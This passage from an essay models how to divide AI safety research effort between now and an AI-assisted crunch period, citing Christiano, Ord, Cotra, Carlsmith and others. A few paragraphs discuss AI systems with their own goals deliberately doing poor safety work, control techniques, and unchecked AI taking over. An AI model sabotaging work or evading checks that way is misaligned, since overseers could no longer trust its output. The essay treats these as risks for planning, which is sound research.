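A decay rate of 12% corresponds to the more pessimistic end of a range that Cook and Corlouer considered, where perhaps only 1% of research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful if AGI does not come until 2050. Even at that rate, k has to be about three. The thresholds in the table count money when the planner spends it. Setting aside half of today's budget takes a higher k, because the savings grow and come to more than half of the spending. At 8.5% growth and 3% decay, it takes a k of 4.3.

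Nobody can store labour, so G for labour is the number of extra working years that a year of recruiting and training adds to the window.

### Why some early work is always worthwhile

At any finite k the best early spending rate is above zero, because in the model the return on the next unit rises without limit as spending approaches zero. Real projects have a minimum size, so a planner with a very large k could reasonably ignore the last sliver of early spending. At the values of k that people usually propose, however, the loss from waiting is substantial. For five years against six months, with η = 0.3 and G = δ = 1:

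| k | Best share of spending in the window | Research lost by saving everything for the window | Research lost by spending everything before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 66% | 15% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 9% | 77% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 95% |

At k = 10, a planner with $1 billion would spend about $54 million a year for five years and then about $730 million in six months. If she saved the whole billion for those six months, she would get a fifth less research than under this plan, and only 3% more than if she had spent at a constant rate throughout. The formula also assumes that a field can absorb a 27-fold jump in its spending rate, which requires trained staff and projects ready to fund.

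*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* records a claim its author occasionally hears, that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time and most present work is marginal. The first part can be true even if the second is false. With G = δ = 1, each period's share of the research at the best schedule equals its share of the spending, so at k = 10 the window produces 73% of all the research. But the last dollar spent in the early years still buys exactly as much as the last dollar spent in the window, so a period's share of the total doesn't tell a planner where the next dollar would do the most good.

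That decision is simpler for a donor who is small compared with the field. She can take everyone else's spending as given, and a unit in the window is worth more to her only if

kG/δ > (s_L/s_E)^(1−η),

where s_L and s_E are now the spending rates of the whole field. If others will spend 20 times as fast in the window as they do today, k has to exceed 8.1 at η = 0.3. If they will spend 50 times as fast, it has to exceed 15. So a donor who expects a rush of money near the deadline needs a much larger late multiplier to justify adding to it.

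### Comparing the thresholds with stated beliefs

In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. Taken as k = 10, this exceeds every six-month threshold in the first table, but not the one-month thresholds at η = 0.1 or 0.3.

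But Christiano added that the average gap was smaller than this, and a planner dividing a whole budget needs the average. Suppose 80% of early projects are each worth a tenth as much as a late project, and the other 20% are worth as much as a late one. Early work is then worth 28% as much as late work on average, and k is 3.6. That is too low to justify putting most of the money into a six-month window at η = 0.3, unless money grows faster than 8.5% a year or research decays faster than 3% a year. If the planner can tell in advance which early projects are in the better 20%, she should fund those now and defer the rest.

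Christiano also expected investment in safety to increase greatly as the risks become more immediate, and a small donor's late money is worth least in that situation. How much less it is worth depends on η, which can be roughly checked against a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. The commenter guessed that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times worse than scaling everything down, because researchers would get in each other's way. If the same effort would move into fewer topics in the first case, and effort on every topic would fall by 30% in the second, a ratio between two and four implies an η of about 0.2 to 0.3. That agrees with Cook's guess, though the remark is brief and could be read in other ways.

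Ord's discount is similar in size to Christiano's, but Ord applied it to decades of late work. With ten early years, twenty late years and η = 0.3, more than half of the money should go to the late period for any k above 0.6, and at k = 10 the share is 98%. For a six-month window, the same k gives 73%. Even with Ord's tenfold figure, his conclusion doesn't carry over to a crunch period of a few months.

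### A late year is not a unit of late effort

Some people conclude from the value of late work that AI progress should speed up. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this argument against slowing down: safety work is probably better just before someone builds the dangerous system, so the best strategy might be to get close to that point. Conjecture, by contrast, had argued that anyone who sees a serious risk of catastrophe from AI should not accelerate public progress without overwhelming reasons.

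Christiano commented that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He found it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today brings the deadline forward by only half a year, because investment, computing power and the training of staff take time to grow. People then lose a year now and get half a year back near the end, so they break even if a late year is worth twice as much as a present one. More generally, losing *a* years now and regaining *b* years later breaks even when late years are *a*/*b* times as valuable.

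The factor of two in this calculation is the value of calendar time, which includes everything that people do in a year, whereas k is the value of one unit of effort. In the notation used above, a late year produces

k × (s_L/s_E)^η

times as much research as an early one. If spending on safety rises tenfold and η is 0.3, a late year produces twice as much research even when k is one. Christiano's break-even condition can therefore hold when there is no late multiplier at all, in which case it gives a donor no reason to save. With k = 10 and a 20-fold rise in spending, on the other hand, a late year produces about 25 times as much. A large value for late calendar time may come mostly from a large k or mostly from extra spending, and extra spending by others is a reason for a small donor to give earlier.

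Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so he did not conclude that people should accelerate AI. He said he might change his mind if it turned out that good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks, and that work in 2023 had mattered very little by comparison.

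His figure for b, the half year regained, is also open to dispute. Conjecture replied that he was treating the current approach to AI as more inevitable than it was, and that without the early language models the field might have taken a very different path. Another commenter reported preliminary, unpublished work at AI Impacts, which looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed the progress that followed. The data were few and probably incomplete, and the commenter had done no rigorous statistics. If the pattern holds for AI, though, b is close to zero, and no value of late time makes up for the year that people lose now.

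## How certain the late gain must be

If planners knew that the crunch period would come, they would only have to ask whether the late multiplier k is large enough, but most don't know that it will. The deadline may fall before the window opens, or the window may open inside a company that sells nothing to outsiders. In either case, money held back for the window buys no research. From here on, the probability q of a usable window is below one, and deferred effort has no value if no usable window opens. As before, unattributed derivations and figures are original.

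### The best share to defer

Give a planner one unit of effort and let d be the share she defers. If the window is usable, her research stock at the deadline is 1 − d + kd. If it isn't, she has only 1 − d. With a logarithmic success function she wants the largest value of

q × ln(1 − d + kd) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − d).

Deferring slightly more raises the first term at a rate of q(k − 1)/(1 − d + kd) and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − q)/(1 − d). At the best share these rates are equal, which gives

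d = (qk − 1)/(k − 1).

If qk is one or less, she should defer nothing.

This is the Kelly formula, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It gives the share of her money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet if she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets. A deferred unit is a stake that returns k units with probability q and nothing otherwise. The planner bets only once, so Kelly's long-run argument doesn't apply to her. She gets the same formula because success is logarithmic in the research stock, which means that halving the stock hurts as much as doubling it helps.

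| Usable-window probability | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 29% |
| q = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 44% | 49% |
| q = 0.7 | 40% | 55% | 67% | 70% |
| q = 0.9 | 80% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The best share to defer stays below q, however large k becomes. At q = 0.5, raising k from 10 to 100 adds five percentage points to that share, while raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 at k = 10 adds 22. So whether AI assistants will make researchers ten or a hundred times as productive has little bearing on how much research to defer. It does affect how much deferring helps. At q = 0.5, the best plan gives the same chance of success as a guaranteed 1.67 units of research when k = 10, and a guaranteed 5.0 units when k = 100.

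Deferring too much can be worse than not deferring at all. At q = 0.5 and k = 10, a planner who defers 89% of her effort, twice the best share, does no better than one who spends everything now. At 95% she does worse, because her plan is only as good as a guaranteed 0.69 units, although her research stock averages 4.8. A planner who maximises the average amount of research would defer everything, because each deferred unit yields qk = 5 units on average.

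The cap survives when spending has diminishing returns within a year. Let w be the part of the final research stock that the window supplies if it is usable. For any returns exponent η, the best deferred share is then

d = q × w.

In the earlier example with five early years, a six-month window, η = 0.3 and k = 10, a planner who is certain of the window puts 73% of her money into it. At q = 0.9 that falls to 63%, and at q = 0.5 to 30%.

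### Other people's work, and money that survives

The formula applies to a planner who controls all the effort. If other people have built a stock S that counts whatever happens, and the planner adds a budget M, the formula gives the share of S + M to defer. In the small example at the start, the field had four units, the planner had four more, q was one half and k was three. The formula gives a share of one quarter, which is two of the eight units, so the planner did best by deferring half of her own budget.

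A donor who supplies 1% of the total can therefore save her whole budget once qk is clearly above one, if the rest of the field is spending now. If others have already saved more than the share the formula gives, she should spend now. Her decision depends at least as much on how much others are saving as on her own view of k.

The calculation also depends on what happens to the savings if the gain doesn't appear. If the deadline arrives without warning, the savings are useless. If the gain never comes but time remains, the planner can spend them on ordinary research at k = 1. This second case drops out of the calculation, because a unit spent late is then worth the same as a unit spent early. The q in the formula therefore becomes the chance of a gain divided by the chance of either a gain or a total loss.

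Suppose the chances are 50% for a tenfold gain, 30% for ordinary late research and 20% for a total loss. Then q is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and the best deferred share is 68%. Counting the ordinary cases as losses would lower that share to 44%. So even if someone puts the chance of a useful crunch period at 50%, the best share still depends on how much of the other 50% is a surprise deadline.

### A multiplier with many possible values

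The same reasoning covers any distribution of k. The first sliver of deferred effort gains the average of k and costs one unit, so a planner should begin deferring when

average of k > 1.

The last sliver is a harder case. Once everything else is deferred, the research stock equals k, and an extra unit has most effect where k is small. Deferring everything is best only if

average of 1/k ≤ 1.

Suppose AI assistants work as hoped with probability 0.5, making k = 20. With probability 0.3, the planner gets only better information, and k = 2. With probability 0.2, computing power becomes so expensive that saved money buys a fifth of the research it would buy today, and k = 0.2. The average of k is 10.6, far above one, so she should defer a good deal. The average of 1/k is 0.025 + 0.15 + 1 = 1.175, with most of the total coming from the last case. This is also above one, so she shouldn't defer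 everything.

Ignoring the rule here does the planner little harm. She does best to defer 94% of her money, and deferring all of it loses about half a per cent of the research. If deferred money is worthless in the bad case, the best share falls to 75%. Any chance that k = 0 makes the average of 1/k infinite, so with a logarithmic success function full deferral is never best, however large the multiplier in the good cases. The logarithm exaggerates the loss at that extreme, because a chance of success cannot fall below zero. But it still correctly ranks partial deferral above full deferral for a planner with no other research to fall back on.

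A planner deciding how much to hold back from the window most needs to know the probability of the worst cases and roughly how bad they are. A forecaster who reports only an average or a "most likely" k leaves this information out.

### Hard problems and easy problems

All these results use the logarithmic success function, under which every doubling of research is equally useful. Cotton-Barratt still defends this as a starting point for research in general, because people often don't know what the best approach looks like. He thinks it fits less well where people understand the available measures and care mainly about the direct effects of those measures. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. It was clear that doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could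 matter a great deal.

An S-shaped curve describes problems of that kind. Let the chance of success be

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−(R − m))),

where m is the amount of research that gives an even chance. Far below m an extra unit does little, close to m it does most, and far above m it does little again. Give the planner two units of effort, q = 0.5 and k = 4. Deferring everything then produces either eight units of research or none, and working early produces two for certain. The chances of success are:

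| Difficulty | All effort early | Half deferred | All deferred | Best share to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (m = 0.5) | 82% | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| Medium (m = 2) | 50% | 61% | 56% | 42% |
| Hard (m = 6) | 2% | 14% | 44% | 100% |

The logarithmic formula defers 33% of effort for the same q and k, whatever the difficulty. In the easy case, two early units already put the planner well above the midpoint, so she would lose more from a failed window than she would gain from a good one, and she should spend about four-fifths of her effort early. In the hard case, two early units are almost useless, and she can get past the midpoint only by saving effort for the window. Saving remains the better choice there even at much worse odds. With q = 0.1, the average of k is 0.4 and the logarithmic formula defers nothing, yet saving everything gives her a 9% chance of success in the hard case, against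 2% for working early.

This may account for some of the disagreement over waiting. Someone who thinks present methods are nowhere near solving the problem can reasonably save all their effort for an unlikely window, while someone who expects moderate effort to be enough should mostly work now, even if both give q and k the same values. It therefore helps to know how hard a person thinks the problem is before taking their preference for waiting as confidence in AI assistants.

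A planner who is unsure about the difficulty has to average over the cases. If she thinks the easy and hard cases are equally likely, deferring everything yields 57% and working early yields 42%, because deferring gains more in the hard case than it loses in the easy one. If her uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, as Cotton-Barratt assumed for problems of unknown difficulty, the logarithmic function is again a fair approximation in the middle of the range.

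### Which questions can people postpone?

Two people mentioned earlier have argued about the size of q for AI strategy, meaning research on how the transition to advanced AI may go and what people should do about it. One is Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, who posted *Which questions can't we punt?* in February 2026. To punt a question is to leave it for later. The field has more open questions than people to work on them. At some point AI systems, along with more interested humans, will bring far more research capacity, so work done now on a question that can wait until then may turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less.

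The essay puts the end of the early period a month or two after capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. The rough guess is that this will happen in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. The essay recommends presuming that questions about later stages should wait, unless there is a positive reason to think a particular question is timely.

It would postpone questions such as how to divide up galaxies, how to design a legal system for living alongside superintelligent agents, and exactly what goals a misaligned AI would need before it preferred a deal to sabotage. Its urgent questions include which parts of society's checks and balances will stop working as AI takes over more tasks, and whether dangerous concentrations of power could form early. It also treats some basic conceptual work as urgent, since AI systems may learn to do research within a given set of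 concepts before they can devise better ones. Even for questions that should wait, it favours a quick first pass, partly in case the decision to wait is wrong.

Ord accepted the logic for questions that are certain to receive over 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answers, but objected that nobody can be certain of this. If a late-stage question has a 50% chance of receiving that much work and a 50% chance of receiving no appreciable extra work, the expected value of present work on it roughly halves, because that work keeps its full value in the second case and less than 1% of it in the first. At a 90% chance of receiving that much work, the expected value falls by about a factor of ten. But one person's best project in one area is quite often more than twice as valuable as their best project in another. Ord concluded that the timing of a question should be one factor in choosing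 what to work on, not a filter.

He then applied the argument to the whole field. If returns are logarithmic and two questions are equally important, but one has a 50% chance of being made redundant, the field should do half as much work on that one as on the other. If the chance is 90%, it should do a tenth as much, which is still far more than a token first pass.

Ord's rule matches the deferral formula for very large k. As k grows, the share of effort that a planner should spend early approaches 1 − q, which is 50% at q = 0.5 and 10% at q = 0.9. The main difference is that Ord's researchers spend the effort they withhold from a late-stage question on a more urgent one instead of saving it.

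Ord wondered whether his all-or-nothing assumption about AI help was affecting his result, and didn't know how best to relax it. One way is to assume logarithmic returns. If later help multiplies the total work on a question by H, a marginal unit of work now keeps 1/H of its value, so its expected value is scaled by the average of 1/H. Suppose H is 1, 6 or 100 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Present work then keeps 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.004, or about 35%, of its value. Most of this comes from the case without help, so the all-or-nothing assumption changes the result little unless a modest amount of help, such as a doubling, is likely.

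Cotton-Barratt, replying for the essay, accepted the arithmetic but questioned the framing. He said that if present work on a late-stage question matters only in worlds where AI help fails to arrive, researchers should explicitly picture those worlds and ask how much influence they have there. He expected such worlds to look significantly worse, but was unsure whether influence over them would be higher or lower. He added that people may be able to avoid those worlds by making sure that AI help does arrive.

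The formula can include this through a weight v, which measures how strongly success responds to extra research in worlds without a usable window, relative to worlds with one. The planner then replaces q with q/(q + (1 − q)v). At q = 0.5 and k = 10, v = 2 lowers the best deferred share from 44% to 26%, and v = 0.5 raises it to 63%. Someone who considers worlds without a usable window almost hopeless should defer more than she would based on q alone.

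Ord agreed that conditioning is the technically correct method. He found it fairly easy within a project but harder when choosing between projects. Within a project, a researcher can write for readers who have no advanced AI to advise them.

They also disagreed about how high the probability of help can be. Ord thought it hard to be more than 90% sure that AI will do a great deal of analysis before an issue comes to a head, because outsiders may lack access to the tools, people may need the analysis early so that new ideas have time to spread, and AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual or philosophical work. Cotton-Barratt replied that a technological singularity would bring enormous progress on many fronts, and that some later tasks will be much harder than the research that would prepare for them. He compared this to people before the industrial revolution,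 who could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. He wanted part of the field's effort, but not all of it, to assume that help will arrive in time.

The analogy supports his view that the capacity will exist, but it is weaker evidence that people will apply it to the right question in time. Humanity had generations between the first factories and the first moon landing, whereas a fast AI transition might leave a year. A probability above 90% seems reasonable for dividing up galaxies, which nobody will be able to do for a long time, but it is harder to defend for rules about the first capable AI agents. The disagreement matters most for the late-stage questions. Under Ord's rule, with one urgent and one late-stage question of equal importance, raising the chance of redundancy from 90% to 99% cuts present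 work on the late-stage question by about nine-tenths, while the urgent question's share rises only from 91% to 99%.

### The conditions behind q

A single number for q hides several separate events. For AI help with safety research, they are:

- useful help arrives before people need the results
- people outside the leading companies can buy or use it, if the plan relies on outsiders
- the companies turn enough of their own AI labour to safety, if the plan relies on them
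- people can trust what the AI systems produce
- those who deferred notice the window in time to act

Each event's probability should be conditional on the earlier events having happened. If a plan needs all five and each has a conditional probability of 80%, q is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Deferring is then worthwhile only if k exceeds about three, and at k = 10 the best share to defer is 25%. To reach q = 0.9, each event would need a probability of about 98%. Not every plan needs all five. A foundation that buys its own AI labour doesn't need the companies' cooperation, and a safety team inside a leading company doesn't need outside access.

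At k = 10, raising the probability q from 0.5 to 0.6 and adjusting the deferred share to match is as good as having 27% more research for certain. People could work on meeting the conditions before the window opens.

Cotra discussed most of them in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. She gave reasons but no probabilities, so her remarks help identify what could go wrong without settling the value of q.

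Dangerous AI capabilities may arrive before the AI tools needed to defend against them. Wiblin's example was a specialised AI that is very good at designing new viruses and exists before any system that understands biology and society well enough to plan a defence. Cotra agreed that defensive AI labour is predicted but not guaranteed, and that people should often specialise now in whatever AI will find hardest during the crunch period. She expects AI to do best where feedback is quick. Developers can train a system on coding at scale because they can quickly check whether a program runs, but they can judge a one-year plan involving thousands of people and robots only after it has finished. An AI might therefore write a convincing white paper on biodefence but be little use in carrying out the plan.

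People could fill some of these gaps by using AI's skill at AI research, as Cotra hopes, but adapting a model to moral philosophy or biodefence would take up part of the window.

Cotra guessed that outsiders will still be able to buy AI labour at the start of the crunch period. In October 2025 she saw a few leading companies within about a month of each other, with no large barriers protecting any of them. Close competition and investors who want quarterly earnings push companies to sell their best systems. But if progress feeds on itself, growth rates rise over time, and the first company to reach a given level pulls further ahead and has less need to sell. Her confidence that outsiders will have access therefore covers only the beginning of the crunch period. A foundation that owns chips as a hedge would also need an agreement with a developer to run the newest models on them.

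A foundation that loses access can go back to paying human researchers if enough time remains, so this is one of the ordinary cases, with k near one. Late in a short window it might do worse, because every other funder would be looking for the same people.

Wiblin noted in his summary of the interview that none of the leading companies had committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour to safety. Cotra thought the plan was more likely to fail because too little labour was redirected than because alignment turned out to be extremely hard. Large organisations are bad at sudden change, so she would like companies to increase the share gradually as their systems improve. She would also like them to report how much human labour, fine-tuning and internal computing power goes to safety and how much to capabilities.

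Making such a promise binding is difficult. Wiblin suggested that the companies could agree to use half their computing power for safety, which would leave their relative positions unchanged. Cotra thought such a contract would probably run into serious antitrust problems. A law with the same aim would have to define safety research, and inspectors would have to ask team leaders what they were working on. She thought this would take regulators with far more technical depth than the current ones.

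An AI system with goals of its own would have a reason to do alignment research badly. Wiblin suggested that AI help would be safer in other fields. Cotra disagreed, because a system that might one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon also has a reason to do poor work on biodefence. It also has a reason to do poor work on tools that help people reason, since clearer thinking might expose it. So AI help would be hard to trust in almost every kind of protective work.

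People can respond by checking everything, but then k falls. If checking a result takes a fifth of the human time that producing it would have taken, each hour of human work yields at most five hours' worth of results, however fast the AI is. If people skip the checks, they give the AI systems the power to take over. So a modeller shouldn't combine a high k that assumes little checking with a high q that assumes reliable results. Control techniques aim to get useful work safely out of systems that people don't fully trust. Cotra was fairly optimistic about them, at least for early systems that are not yet far more capable than humans. She hoped that companies would have to disclose any failure of control and that this would lead to a slowdown, but humans would then have to do the safety research on their own.

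Standard tests are a poor way to notice the crunch period, because scores level off near the maximum and developers move on to harder tests. Cotra did not think that perfect scores on the tests available at the time would show that a system could threaten the world. The clearest signal would be a company finding research insights faster than before, though this also comes late. She wanted companies to publish their best internal test scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, even when they had no product to release. She also wanted to know what fraction of changes to their code AI systems had mostly written and mostly reviewed, because this shows how much authority people have handed over to them.

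Companies have commercial reasons to withhold such figures, since fast progress attracts imitators, slow progress worries investors, and reports of models behaving deceptively are embarrassing. Cotra still preferred publication to confidential reports to a government office, because the office would have too few technical staff to interpret the evidence quickly and persuade others. She also thought that rumours at San Francisco parties don't move decision-makers in Washington, London or Brussels. She mentioned California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as legislation that focuses on transparency.

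Even a funder who sees the signal may hesitate. Wiblin imagined the fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing to show for it. Cotra added that AI might be excellent at mathematics and technical safety work but poor at assessing grants, so a foundation's staff would not learn from their own daily work that the moment had come. She suggested that foundations regularly test whether AI can do their grantees' work, and track grants that pay for AI labour separately to see whether their share rises as the systems improve. With η = 0.3, a foundation that loses two months of a six-month window to hesitation and spends the same money in the remaining four gets about a quarter less research from it.

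## When early work makes later AI-assisted work more productive

The calculations so far add early and late research, counting a unit of effort in the crunch period as k units today, and assume that neither affects the value of the other. That assumption may be wrong, because researchers who reach the crunch period without knowing which questions to ask, or how to tell a good answer from a bad one, may get little out of even very capable assistants. In that case early work raises the value of late work, and a large k can be a reason to do more research now.

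### Adding and multiplying

The AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel drew this distinction in his 2025 post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, humans do some alignment research, AI does more, and things go well if the total is enough to solve alignment. He thought people who expect most of the relevant work to happen at crunch time have this model in mind.

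In the multiplicative model, human experts manage many AI researchers, and their ability to direct and judge the output limits how much they can use. Halving human understanding therefore reduces research output as much as halving AI labour. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that each unit of understanding people build today would be worth ten times as much in the crunch period, though he gave no data for the figure. He also wanted people to start now on ambitious ideas that the next generation of models is unlikely to make obsolete.

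Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, writing in *rohinmshah's shortform*, is closer to the additive view. He thinks about AI-driven alignment research much as he thinks about hiring, in that there is a lot of work and more workers get more of it done. Hiring has risks, such as a manager choosing someone whose work looks good only because the manager is bad at evaluating it. Shah considers such risks more severe with AI, but they don't change his overall approach.

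The comparison with hiring holds as long as reviewers can keep up with the work. Once they can't, faster assistants don't increase usable output, but doubling the number of reviewers doubles it.

More AI labour may not produce proportionally more research. *Does AI speed up research?* (2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. A modeller who uses the additive model should therefore cap late AI work at what the assistants can do. Early human work on problems beyond that cap keeps its full value.

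### One formula for both models

Let x be early effort and y late effort, and write

R = (x^ρ + (ky)^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is a number no larger than one that measures how easily late effort can replace early effort. At ρ = 1 this is the additive model, R = x + ky. At ρ = 0 the formula breaks down as written, but with a weight of one half on each term it approaches √(x × ky). This is the multiplicative model with a square root, which leaves the best split unchanged. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of early effort limits R however much late effort there is.

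Economists use such formulas for people and machines. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives AI-written newsletters that people have to check and edit as an example of ρ = 0. *The Technology of Skill Formation* (Cunha and Heckman, 2007) models a similar effect in child development, which it calls dynamic complementarity: skills gained early make later teaching more productive. The 2022 spending model with the fire alarm has a related parameter that lets past research make further research cheaper.

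Suppose for now that the crunch period is certain. The planner has a budget x + y and does best when one more unit adds the same amount to R in either period. Another unit of early effort adds an amount proportional to x^(ρ−1), and another unit of late effort adds one proportional to k^ρ × y^(ρ−1). Setting the two equal gives

y/x = k^(ρ/(1−ρ)).

The exponent has the same sign as ρ. A larger late multiplier therefore moves effort into the crunch period when ρ is above zero and into the present when ρ is below zero. The best share of effort to spend early is:

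| ρ | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10, with a 50% chance of a usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9% | 1% | 65% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| −1 | 59% | 76% | 91% | 83% |

At ρ = −1 and k = 10, a small amount of late effort produces as much as the early work can support, so most of the budget should go to early work. At k = 100, it takes even less late effort, and the share that should go to early work rises further.

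The last column uses the logarithmic success function and assumes that early work still counts by itself if no usable window opens. Under these assumptions, the best early share varies by 27 percentage points across the four values of ρ, instead of 76. The choice of model therefore matters most to people confident that the window will open.

The formula gives early and late work equal weight. At ρ = 0, the early share equals the early weight, so a modeller who thinks direction-setting accounts for a fifth of the result should set the early share at 20%, whatever the value of k.

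For ρ between zero and one, the formula is another way to write diminishing returns. It gives the same split as the earlier model with η = ρ, two periods of equal length, and assistants that act like additional researchers. Adding a positive ρ to a model that already includes η therefore risks counting diminishing returns twice. Late work depends on early work only when ρ is zero or less.

Estimates of a similar parameter for a related question show how uncertain ρ is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), between computing power and human thinking in AI research. An elasticity of zero means that neither input can replace the other. One specification gives 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. The other, which counts experiments close to the scale of the leading models, gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable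 from zero. If these estimates applied to early and late safety work at k = 10, the best early share would be 3% with an elasticity of 2.58 and 91% with an elasticity of zero.

A planner who can't tell which case applies can limit the loss by splitting her effort evenly between early and late work. With k = 10 and a window that is certain to occur, an even split produces 79% of the maximum research output whether ρ is 0.5 or −1, and 55% if the additive model is right. If she plans for ρ = 0.5 and it is actually −1, she gets 16%, while planning for −1 when it is actually 0.5 gets her 53%.

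For a small donor, what everyone else does matters more. Suppose the rest of the field will put 20 times as much effort into the crunch period as into the years before it, and k is 10. An early dollar is then worth a tenth of a late dollar at ρ = 1, 1.4 late dollars at ρ = 0.5, and 20 late dollars at ρ = 0.

### What early work would have to be

Many experiments on today's models fit the additive case. If an assistant can later repeat a study in an afternoon, on the system that matters, doing it today saves only an afternoon. A literature survey or a coding library might have ρ around 0.5, because it makes late work easier but assistants could rebuild it. For ρ to be zero or less, early work has to supply something that late effort can't produce in time.

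Training researchers early may make later AI-assisted work more productive. When a reader asked Gietelink Oldenziel whether current safety research is mainly a way of training researchers, he said he hadn't meant that, but he thought both the training and the results mattered. Another reader found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer already, because they usually gave several convincing wrong answers before the right one. If that remains true in the crunch period, late output will depend on how many people already know the subject well, and nobody can train them in a few months.

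Building agreement among people is another kind of early work that makes later AI-assisted work more productive. If safety teams, company leaders and regulators disagree about what evidence would show that a model is safe, more studies won't settle the matter. AI assistants can draft the standards, but people still have to read, debate and accept them. Clearly posed problems and good tests may also be worth producing early, though AI systems may learn to produce them.

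A commenter on the post compared two ways for a researcher to prepare for AI systems that will work on her favourite problem. She could study the problem now, so that she can supervise the systems as a professor supervises doctoral students. Or she could work on oversight, the methods for monitoring and checking AI systems, so that developers can use stronger models without added risk. The commenter preferred oversight, because a lack of supervising skill would not hold research back for long and better oversight would also help with other researchers' problems.

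Someone else in the thread objected that nobody can tell when two uses of AI carry the same risk, because experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from 0.0001% to 99% and making them meaningful would take fundamental research. The commenter replied that the comparison concerns a particular model in a particular deployment, after testing, and that the safety team only needs to be equally worried about both.

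In the formula, knowledge of a topic is part of x, while better oversight raises k. If the window is certain to be usable and the split is optimal, doubling k from 10 to 20 doubles the research at ρ = 1 but adds only 41% at ρ = 0 and 16% at ρ = −1. So the commenter's preference makes most sense if researchers or their assistants can learn a topic quickly, as the commenter expected. But better oversight also makes the window more likely to be usable, which helps at any ρ.

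The thread also contains a list of what to work on before the crunch period:

- problems that people must solve before AI can speed up research safely and usefully, such as oversight
- problems that AI will speed up least, such as very conceptual questions and policy
- problems that a few years of work could make easy for AI to speed up, for example the theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation

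Policy and conceptual questions are on the list even if work on them doesn't improve the assistants. For these questions k is close to one, so people gain little by postponing them.

### Which alignment research is hardest to hand over

The value of ρ also depends on which tasks the assistants can take over. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models the gain in any field as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A forecast that gives only the speed-up on tasks AI can do leaves out the share of tasks and the bottlenecks.

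In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether a number goes up, such as a model's score on an honesty test. In what he calls normal science, they interpret experiments and check predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the far future, they can only think and argue. People have a good record of judging normal science but a weak one of judging conceptual research, where disagreements last.

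Like Cotra, Carlsmith thinks a task is easier to automate when developers can tell good work from bad. He is therefore fairly optimistic about handing empirical alignment research over to AI and most worried about conceptual work, such as building threat models or combining diverse evidence into a verdict on whether a system is safe. He also sees practical obstacles, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback, and AI usually performs better on tasks for which people have built suitable tools and training. Both obstacles are reasons to prepare datasets and tools now.

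A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspected that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. The commenter's reasons were that developers can ultimately measure AI capabilities by revenue or chip production, and can recover from a failure and try again, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement.

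*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. An important example is deciding what a test on a safe, weak model implies about a strong one. Because training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to check for. For instance, an AI doing research might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

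They add that a set of individually correct papers can still support a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The odds that it is start even, and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and provide no evidence about the model if the assumption is false. The probability is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. More papers of the same kind would barely reduce it, whereas an early, independent test of the assumption could.

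Carlsmith accepts that building a safety case is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI that matches the top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. That AI could then run many experiments on ways of evaluating conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that such experiments will be enough, because people can't check directly whether skill on testable tasks carries over to untestable ones, and deploying a misaligned system may do irreversible harm before anyone notices the error. Whether early conceptual work is essential depends largely on which view is right.

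Evidence from measurable tasks is encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten such failures, but warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

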